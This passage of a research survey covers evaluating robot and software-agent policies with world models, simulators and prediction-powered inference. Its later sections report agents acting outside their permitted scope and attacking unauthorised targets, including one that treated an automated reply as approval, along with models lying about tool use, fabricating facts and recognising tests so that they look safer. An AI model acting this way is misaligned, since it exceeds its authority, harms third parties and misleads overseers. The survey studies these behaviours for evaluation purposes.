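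A shortage of recorded failures doesn't always make a model optimistic. A likely reason is that generated video can break down in ways that prevent success, such as when an object loses its shape or disappears. MiraBench's test can't detect excess pessimism because it only uses actions that should fail. The more consistent problem across LIBERO and RoboTwin is that simulated success rates change too little when the scene changes, whether they stay too high or too low.

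None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training the same model twice on equal amounts of data, once with many real failures and once with few, and comparing the two versions' forecasts for the same policies.

### Training on altered actions

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the bias without recording new failures. They changed the end point of a recorded arm movement, calculated the joint positions needed to reach it, and had their world model generate several videos of the result. They had no real video of the altered movement for comparison, but people can tell that a generated video is wrong when it shows an object rising after a missed grasp.

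The researchers used human labels of such defects to train a vision-language model as a judge. The judge scored each generated video for defects in the robot, the objects and the interaction between them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the world model more likely to produce videos that scored well.

Three people checked videos of 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made each video. This training reduced the share of videos with interaction defects from 48.12% to 6.25%, and the share with object defects from 31.88% to 3.12%. This is strong evidence that the videos became more plausible, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If a gripper clips a cup, a video of the cup wobbling may look as natural as one of it falling over, although only one of those would happen.

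Li and colleagues also tested how well DreamTrue predicts policy success. They ran four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, which gave 240 runs, and replayed the recorded actions in DreamTrue and in another world model, Ctrl-World:

| Result | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Failed runs shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successful runs shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |

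Most of the improvement comes from showing fewer false successes, as we would expect if the training made the model less optimistic. But DreamTrue and Ctrl-World differ in many other ways, including their training data and how they receive actions, so the drop from 12.92 to 7.08 points doesn't isolate the effect of the altered actions. Measuring that effect would require the same test on DreamTrue before this stage of training, which Li and colleagues don't report. The reference runs also came from a simulator, and the test was open loop, so it didn't show how a policy would respond to DreamTrue's images.

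Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM in a similar way, with one reward for following the altered actions and another for physical plausibility. Both rewards were necessary. When rewarded only for plausibility, the model tended to generate almost motionless scenes, which break no physical laws but don't reflect the robot's commands.

Training with both rewards modestly reduced the error in the recovered actions, from 0.355 to 0.332. HF-WM compared only the finished model with real robots, so this stage of training may have contributed little to the close agreement.

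### Training for longer rollouts

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, worked on the breakdown of video over time. Their model, PersistWorld, starts from Ctrl-World, which learned to continue real video but has to continue its own output during a long rollout. The additional training works as follows:

1. The model generates between zero and nine short clips in a row, each continuing from the one before.
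2. From that point, it generates 16 alternative continuations.
3. The training program scores each one by how closely it matches the real recording.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Because the number of clips in the first step varies, the model learns to continue both slightly and badly damaged video. In rollouts of about 11 seconds, PersistWorld's video was closer to the real recording than Ctrl-World's in about 98% of cases. People comparing the two preferred PersistWorld's 80% of the time.

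The reinforcement learning may matter less than practice on imperfect video. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version that continued its own output but learned by copying the real recording, without ranking alternatives. It scored almost as well on image quality as the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Across three policies on three tasks, PersistWorld's assessments had a correlation of 0.822 with real robot results, against 0.796 for Ctrl-World. With so few policies, that difference is far too small to be convincing. The mean maximum rank violation differed more clearly, at 0.006 for PersistWorld and 0.053 for Ctrl-World, so PersistWorld's ranking mistakes mattered less.

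Steadier video should reduce false failures caused by a cup dissolving halfway through a run. It may not help the model predict when the cup will slip, because the training rewards compare images and don't directly check contact or grip.

HF-WM and PersistWorld have had some comparison with physical robots, while DreamTrue's policy test used only a simulator. WorldFailBench included none of the three, and their own policy tests compared success rates and rankings, but not why the policies failed or which conditions caused the failures.

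## 2025–2026: correcting simulated results with a few real trials

Better training reduces a world model's errors but doesn't remove them. Developers can also accept a flawed simulator, measure its average error in a few trials run both in simulation and in reality, and subtract that error from the simulated result. The simulator can then reduce the number of real trials needed, even if its success rates are wrong.

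Suppose the clothes robot succeeds in 72% of 1,000 simulated runs. Its developers draw 50 more starting points from the same range and test the robot from each one, once in reality and once in simulation. The robot succeeds in 30 of the real runs (60%) and 35 of the simulated ones (70%). The simulated success rate was 10 percentage points too high on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62%.

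The real trials alone give an estimate of 60%. The corrected estimate is 2 points higher because the simulated robot did slightly worse on the 50 paired starts than on the other 1,000, which suggests that those 50 were a little harder than usual.

### Why the bias cancels

Let s be the result of a simulated run and r the result of a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. With N simulated runs and n separate pairs,

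estimate = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ).

If the long-run success rate is S in simulation and R in reality, the first part averages S and the second averages R − S, so their sum averages R, whatever S is. The estimate would be right on average even if the simulator showed success every time, because the second part would subtract the real failure rate from 100%.

The simulator's quality affects the precision of the estimate instead. Because the two sets of runs are independent,

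variance = Var(s)/N + Var(r − s)/n.

Simulated runs are cheap, so developers can make the first term tiny. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs:

Var(r − s) = Var(r) + Var(s) − 2ρ√(Var(r) × Var(s)).

This correlation differs from the one across policies in the video studies. A simulator might give two policies the right success rates, 80% and 40%, but show them failing from the wrong starting points. The correlation across policies would then be perfect even if the correlation across pairs were zero.

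If the success rate is 60% in both real and simulated trials, both variances are 0.24. With 50 real trials alone, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points. If each real trial is paired with a simulated one and the correlation ρ between paired results is 0.8, the variance of the differences is 0.096. Combining the 50 pairs with 1,000 simulated runs then gives a standard error of √(0.24/1,000 + 0.096/50), or about 4.6 points. It would take about 111 real trials alone to be as precise.

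If ρ is only 0.4, the variance of the differences is 0.288, which is more than the variance of the real results. The standard error rises to 7.7 points, so the developers would have gotten a more precise estimate from the real trials alone. When the real and simulated success rates are equal, the variance of the differences equals the share of pairs that disagree, which is about 10% in the previous case and 29% in this one.

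### Giving the simulation less weight

The remedy is to multiply every simulated result by a weight, w:

estimate = (w/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − w sᵢ).

The bias still cancels, because the formula adds and subtracts the same multiple of S. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. Luo and colleagues derive the best weight,

w = N/(N + n) × ρ × √(Var(r)/Var(s)),

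which gives a variance of

Var(r)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

This is never larger than Var(r)/n, the variance from real trials alone. For the example above, the standard errors are as follows, with the equivalent number of real trials in brackets:

| Correlation across pairs | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.6 points (111 trials) | 4.3 points (128 trials) |
| 0.4 | 7.7 points (40 trials) | 6.4 points (59 trials) |
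| 0 | 9.9 points (24 trials) | 6.9 points (50 trials) |

Pairing n real trials with simulated ones gives an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials alone would give, no matter how many more simulations the developers run. Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If ρ is 0.8, 50 pairs are equivalent to at most 139 real trials.

Developers have to estimate the weight from the pairs, and with few pairs they may get it wrong. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also introduces a small bias, which separate data would avoid.

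Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the unweighted method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed it for any field in which measurements are hard to obtain but a program can easily predict them. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few galaxies by hand and let a program classify the rest. The method makes no assumptions about how the program works, so it suits a neural world model. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's error rates are valid, whereas those of an earlier method are valid only under very strong assumptions. *PPI++* (2023) added a way to choose the weight automatically.

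### Chance limits what pairing can save

Even with a perfect simulator, the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes can be low. If a robot has a 60% chance of success from every starting point, a real run and a simulated run from the same point succeed or fail independently, so the correlation is zero and pairing them does not reduce the number of real trials needed.

Pairing helps when some starts are harder than others. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time from half of its starts and 10% from the rest. If a perfect simulator ran each start once, its results would have a correlation of 0.64 with the real results. Averaging many simulated runs from each start would raise the correlation to 0.8, because it removes the randomness in the simulated results but not in the single real run.

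### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a Franka Panda robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, and called their method SureSim. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then rebuilt the arm's workspace in a conventional physics simulator. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 other objects from an existing collection of 3D models.

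One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The arm tried each object from five positions, and the researchers averaged the scores, which included partial credit for a successful grasp, so the 60 pairs in each analysis represent 300 runs of the real arm. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each π0 trial used one object in one position.

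To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed in both worlds and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. They then worked out how many real trials would have given an equally narrow confidence interval without simulation:

| Test | Correlation across pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | About 0.7 | Over 25% |
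| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last test, π0 had an average real score of 98%, which left hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the differences between real and simulated scores.

The savings are smaller than the variance formula suggests. For the tomato policy, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences, so with unlimited simulation 60 pairs should be worth about 116 real trials. A saving of 25% makes them worth only about 80. The gap is probably due to SureSim's stronger guarantee. Its intervals are valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores, and such intervals are wide when data are scarce. The differences can also range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a score.

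That guarantee has some value. Badithela and colleagues ran a test in which one simulator setting stood in for reality, and found that Luo and colleagues' method, which relies on an estimated variance, could miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew.

Whether a 20–25% saving justifies the modelling depends on how often a laboratory can reuse it. The laboratory can keep the 3D models and the workspace for later policies, but the simulator's error may change with the policy, so each new policy needs its own paired real and simulated trials.

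### Sim2Val on cars and a walking robot

The largest reduction in real trials comes from driving. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues estimated a car's average distance from the nearest vehicle by pairing 138 real intersection events with simulations of the same scenes and adding 781 scenes that they only simulated. Across the pairs, the real and simulated distances had a correlation above 0.9. The combined estimate had 83% less variance than one from the real data alone. Matching its precision without simulation would have taken 807 real events. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate could have been no more precise than one from 919 real events, because there were only 919 scenes in total.

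Some of this agreement probably comes from the scenes themselves. On a narrow street, other vehicles pass close by no matter what the policy does, so the distance to them will be short in both simulation and reality.

The saving would not carry over to crashes, because 138 pairs would probably include no crashes, real or simulated. The measured error would then be zero, but simulation and reality could still disagree in about 2% of events, which is a very large margin for a crash rate.

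The results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity in 200 real runs, each paired with a simulated one, and ran 400 more simulations. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, so the simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real tracking error from the simulated one and the commanded velocity. Using 50 pairs for training raised the correlation to 0.62 but left fewer pairs for the estimate. The better of two versions used 40 pairs for training and reduced the variance by 6%, about as much as 13 more real runs would have. They say that 38% more real tests would have been necessary, but this figure appears to leave out the training pairs. Much of the higher correlation may come from the commanded velocity, which developers know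 without running a simulation.

### Estimates without pairs

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) takes a weighted average of real results, using simulators to set the weights without pairing individual simulated and real runs. Before each real trial, the method compares the average so far with the forecast from a bank of simulators. The next result gets little weight if the two are close and more if they are far apart. The average therefore tends to settle near the forecast, which helps if the forecast is accurate.

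They tested the method on a small robot arm that had to move a bucket about 10 centimetres, using 119 real trials. The "simulators" were simple probability distributions, with no model of the arm. With 30 trials at a time, most banks of distributions gave more accurate estimates than the plain average, but a deliberately skewed bank did not. The groups of 30 overlapped, and the "true" error came from the same 119 trials, so the experiment is more an illustration than a strong test. The practical version of the method also hasn't been proven to come close to the ideal one.

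Testers often check the results after each trial and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, which makes an ordinary interval unreliable. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with intervals that remain valid however often testers check. Its examples are synthetic.

### Pairs for video world models

None of these hardware tests used a video world model, and Badithela and colleagues list such models as future work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to generated video in *Beyond Binary Success*, where they use a few paired real runs to calibrate simulations in scenes reconstructed from images.

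Developers of video models already collect suitable pairs of real and simulated runs, but mainly to check their models. *PiL-World* (2026) runs the same policy on a robot and in generated video, starting from the same first observation and instruction. Tu and colleagues matched 540 real and simulated runs, but they report the correlation across policies, not across pairs. They probably replayed recorded actions, in which case the paired method would save no real trials, because every extra simulation would need actions from another real run.

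The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for paired checks of both the generated video and the automated judge. The paired estimate can correct errors from both at once if people score the real runs and the same automated judge scores all the simulated ones.

Developers would need even fewer real trials if they could reuse one policy's correction for the next. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, provide some evidence on this from 45 policies on each of two locomotion tasks, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. In one task, the world model's average error was similar across policies from the same training run. In the other it varied considerably, so reusing a correction would have worked much better in the first.

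The researchers also ran different policies from the same starting points, hoping that the model would make similar errors for each policy and that these would cancel in a comparison. The errors had correlations of only 0.007 and 0.090, and matching the starting points changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. The policies soon reached different states, where the model made different errors. Even so, the model ranked the policies well in both tasks.

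### The condition behind the guarantee

The correction is valid only if the pairs and the extra simulations are both random samples from the range of scenarios that the claim covers. Suppose the simulator overestimates the clothes robot's success by 5 points when the basket is near and by 30 when it is far away. If 80% of the pairs have a near basket, the average correction is 10 points. In a home where the basket is far away half the time, the correction should be 17.5 points, so the corrected estimate would still be 7.5 points too high.

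Developers can fix this by giving the far-basket pairs more weight, as in importance sampling. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar for road tests, which often concentrate on interesting or dangerous situations. But reweighting needs at least some pairs from every relevant condition. In simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, severe changes in lighting alone cut the best policy's success at grasping the correct part of an object from 80% to 15%. An operator would therefore learn little about a dim warehouse from pairs collected in a bright laboratory.

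SureSim met this condition only approximately, because its extra simulated objects came from a different collection. With four positions, π0 scored 82% in simulation on the paired objects and 77% on the extra ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from 82.5%, the average in the real trials, to about 78%. The extra objects may have been harder, but the lower figure is right for them only if the simulator's average error is the same for both collections.

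The trials also have to be independent, so Mahboob and colleagues switched their robot arm off and on and let it cool for at least a minute before each trial.

### Why an unseen condition has no pairs

A delivery robot that has never driven on a ramp steeper than 2 degrees has no real result to compare with its simulated result on an 8-degree ramp. Until it makes a real run there, the operator has to use a correction from gentler ramps. If the simulator was 10 points too optimistic on those, subtracting 10 points from the new forecast assumes that the error is the same on the steeper ramp. But the wheels may begin to slip at 5 degrees, and results from the gentler ramps can't show whether the simulator handles slipping correctly.

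A worst-case calculation avoids this assumption when the new condition is a small part of the job. If the robot succeeds in 62% of familiar deliveries and 10% of future deliveries will use the steep ramp, its overall success rate must be between 55.8% (if it always fails on the ramp) and 65.8% (if it always succeeds there).

A more general bound multiplies the range of the simulator's average error across conditions by the total variation distance between the tested conditions and those in deployment. If the average error is always between 0 and 20 points and the distance is 0.25, the correction is wrong by at most 5 points. Ariq and Ahmad use the same inequality to bound how much a model's errors can differ between two policies that visit different states.

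When every delivery uses the steep ramp, the distance is 1, and the bound is only as reliable as the limit on the error. Engineers would have to justify that limit from what they know about the wheels and the surface, because they can't estimate it from the pairs.

Changing the policy causes a similar problem for a model's stated uncertainty. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) keeps a world model fixed and changes only the distribution used to calibrate its uncertainty. Its physical experiment uses 192 single-step predictions from 15 robot-arm episodes, so it is a much narrower test than measuring error over a whole task.

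Engineers can also approach the new condition in stages, running a few pairs at 3 degrees, then at 4, and stopping if the simulator's error starts to grow. This works if the error changes gradually, which it may not. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, turning a bottle by 20 degrees took a policy from complete success to complete failure. The steps therefore need to be small, and a few pairs at each step will reveal only large changes.

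Choosing real trials carefully makes a small number of them more informative. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests ways of using a statistical model to choose up to 100 real trials across camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator's error is largest. Trials chosen this way are not a simple random sample, so the estimate has to account for each trial's probability of being chosen.

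*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proposes a rule for expensive experiments in fields such as chemistry and materials science. Researchers may freely use predictions to suggest candidates, but must base every certified conclusion on real evaluations. Under this rule, the operator could use simulation to decide which ramp to try next, but could certify the robot for 8-degree ramps only after real trials at that angle.

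## 2023–2026: simulated tests of software agents

Agents built on language models can work entirely through software, reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Real trials are cheap, but some are too risky to run because an agent that deletes the wrong records or emails the wrong customers can do lasting damage. Developers can simulate the work first, as they would for a robot.

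A company might want an agent to remove duplicate invoices from its financial records. The initial condition consists of the files, accounts, permissions and instructions that the agent starts with. A rollout is a series of commands and replies. The agent asks for a list of invoices and receives one, deletes an entry and receives a confirmation, and continues until it reports that it has finished.

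The replies to an agent's actions can come from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which commands run on real software but can't affect anything outside. At the end, testers can check the agent's work directly, for example by opening the accounts and counting the invoices. A language model can also write the replies, which saves building a copy of every system. But testers then have only a transcript, and a person or another model has to judge from it whether the agent did the job.

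A mistake in a simulation's starting conditions can change what its result means. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Agents had to take over a simulated company network, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. But a set-up error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what an attacker already inside the network could do, but not whether the agent could have broken in.

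### Language models as simulated environments

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early simulated test of software agents. In ToolEmu, one language model imitates the tools that another is trying to use, so testers can look for risky behaviour without building the tools.

The imitation has to stay consistent. If the agent deletes a file at step 3 and lists the folder at step 40, the file must be missing from the list. A general-purpose language model may still include the file, or may report that a command worked when the real system would have rejected it. Some video models make a similar error when they show a cup rising after a missed grasp.

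The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that Alibaba's researchers trained specifically for this job. They cover seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and Android phones. For phones, browsers and desktops, the models predict a text description of the screen rather than a picture. Training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages:

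1. In continual pre-training, the model learned from recorded commands and replies how environments change.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reason about the next state before writing the reply.
3. In reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for replies that met written criteria and passed fixed rules.

To measure fidelity, the Qwen researchers recorded five leading models working on nine established agent benchmarks. A judge then scored the simulated replies on five dimensions, using the real replies as a reference. The researchers report that their model scored significantly higher than existing frontier models.

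These scores measure the quality of individual replies, but an operator wants to know the outcome of the whole task. Even if 99% of the simulator's replies are right, a task with 200 commands will contain two wrong ones on average. Some errors would make no difference, but a reply that reports a failed backup as successful could change the rest of the agent's actions. A direct test of the simulator's usefulness for assessment would run several agents in both the simulator and the real environments and compare their success rates.

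Fidelity also depends on how much information the simulator receives about the starting state. For a terminal, the Qwen researchers' prompt lists the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working folder. They point out that a sufficiently detailed initial state, together with the history and the current command, considerably narrows the possible replies. The model has to invent any details it isn't given. If the prompt omits the Python version, for example, even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether a script that needs a recent version will run.

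Testers can also use the prompt to create rare faults. In one example, the simulated machine has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so a large software package downloads but then fails to install.

The Qwen researchers trained agents in such simulations and report larger gains than from training in real environments alone. This is evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts performance. For example, an agent that practises with a full disk every second day could get better at handling full disks, but its success rate in those simulations would underestimate its success rate at a company whose disks are rarely full.

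### Replaying a past deployment

For a chatbot that is already in use, developers have a large supply of realistic starting points in its past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of using them at OpenAI:

1. They drew a uniform sample of messages from users' conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
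2. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. Another model checked the reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind became the forecast.
5. After release, they measured the same behaviours in real use.

Each rollout is one reply long, so errors have little time to build up, but the method misses anything that develops as the user responds. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

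The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results. They did this after the model's release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

They compared the replay method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which cover only disallowed content such as hate or harassment. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

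That correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and knowing which are common raises the correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues tested that simple assumption too. Their forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning in 8 of 11 cases, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change. Four of the results for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

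| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have given developers a valuable warning, because the rate of lying about tools tripled. The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall in a rate that also tripled.

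To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release. Any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what people asked. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference in how the replay generated replies, which they have since fixed.

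Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the test was still useful for finding large problems.

The replay is poorly suited to very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The importance sampling used for simulated crashes could help, and Williams and colleagues suggest something similar. However, it has to start from conversations in which the failure can occur.

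### Replaying work that uses tools

An agent fixing a program may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave it four aids:

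- the record of the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

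Both the simulator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might spot errors that this one missed. The continuations also used a newer agent, GPT-5.5, so the judge could have detected differences between the agents as well as in the tools. Checking whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour is a better test of forecasting. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates were similar to those in real internal use.

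OpenAI has used this kind of simulation to inform deployment decisions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have a cause other than better behaviour in real use.

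### When an agent recognises a test

A language model may detect from a task's wording that it is being tested and act differently as a result, whereas a robot arm's policy should treat a simulated banana like a real one if the images match.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safety, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its work will be monitored or graded:

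| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Model's reasoning mentioned a safety test | Model's reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones, as we would expect, since everything before the last reply was real. The purpose-built tests were easy to recognise, often from details like exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working, or may think about it without writing it down, so none of the three columns gives the true rate of recognition.

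Training can make a model more likely to notice that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. More recently, Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so the figures don't show a steady trend.

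A new model can look safer than it is if it is better at recognising tests. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of the runs it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the simulated runs, its overall rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%. If the next version recognises 80% but otherwise behaves the same, the rate drops to 3.6%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by almost half, even though the agent would behave the same in real use.

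OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its results, though there is no evidence that it explains Astra's lower number of flags. Testers can't solve the problem by discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test. Agents sometimes recognize a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may contain easier or less suspicious tasks than the full set.

The bias can also go the other way, because an agent that believes nothing is real may do things in a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere. That belief can be wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in which evaluators had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet.

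### AISI's simulated and live runs

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a full simulation with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the test's scope without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI's *Blog* lists the study under 28 September 2026.

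Astra's rate may partly depend on how the simulation answered its requests for permission. Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused, which could have lowered Astra's rate without affecting those of Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. Astra still occasionally attacked outside the permitted scope after AISI rewrote the instructions to state it more clearly.

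OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The two tests used different situations, so both results could be correct. A company choosing between the models would need to know which test more closely resembled the work it planned to give them.

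AISI had already seen agents misbehave outside a simulation. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The target network was simulated, but the agents had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

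These results are only a weak check on the simulation. Sol acted outside its scope in one of its 35 live runs, or 2.9%, which looks reasonably close to the simulated rate of 6.3%. But one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, so even a perfectly matched test of this size would have been unlikely to show a discrepancy with the simulation.

The tests were also poorly matched. The simulated figure counts completed attacks, while the live one counts any run with an unsanctioned action, including unsuccessful attempts. The agents had different tasks, and in some live runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended scope. The live runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI also can't be certain whether the agents understood they were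 acting in the real world.

### What a matched comparison would need

The closest safe equivalent to a live run would use real software on an isolated network, with volunteers playing the people the agent might contact. Testers would run the same version of a model there and in the simulation, in paired trials with the same instructions, files, permissions, tools and time limit. Each run would start from a clean copy so that no agent could find what another left behind. Supervisors in both settings would follow the same rules when answering permission requests.

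The testers would also need a single definition of an unsanctioned action. Judges who didn't know which setting each transcript came from would count the runs that contained such an action. The testers should also measure how often the agent recognises each setting as a test. If it recognised the simulation more often, that could explain a difference in behaviour, rather than inaccurate replies.

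Suppose Sol's rate was 6.3% in the simulation and twice that on the isolated network. The test would then need about 330 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with ordinary unpaired statistics. Pairing runs by starting state could reduce that number if some starting states were much riskier than others.
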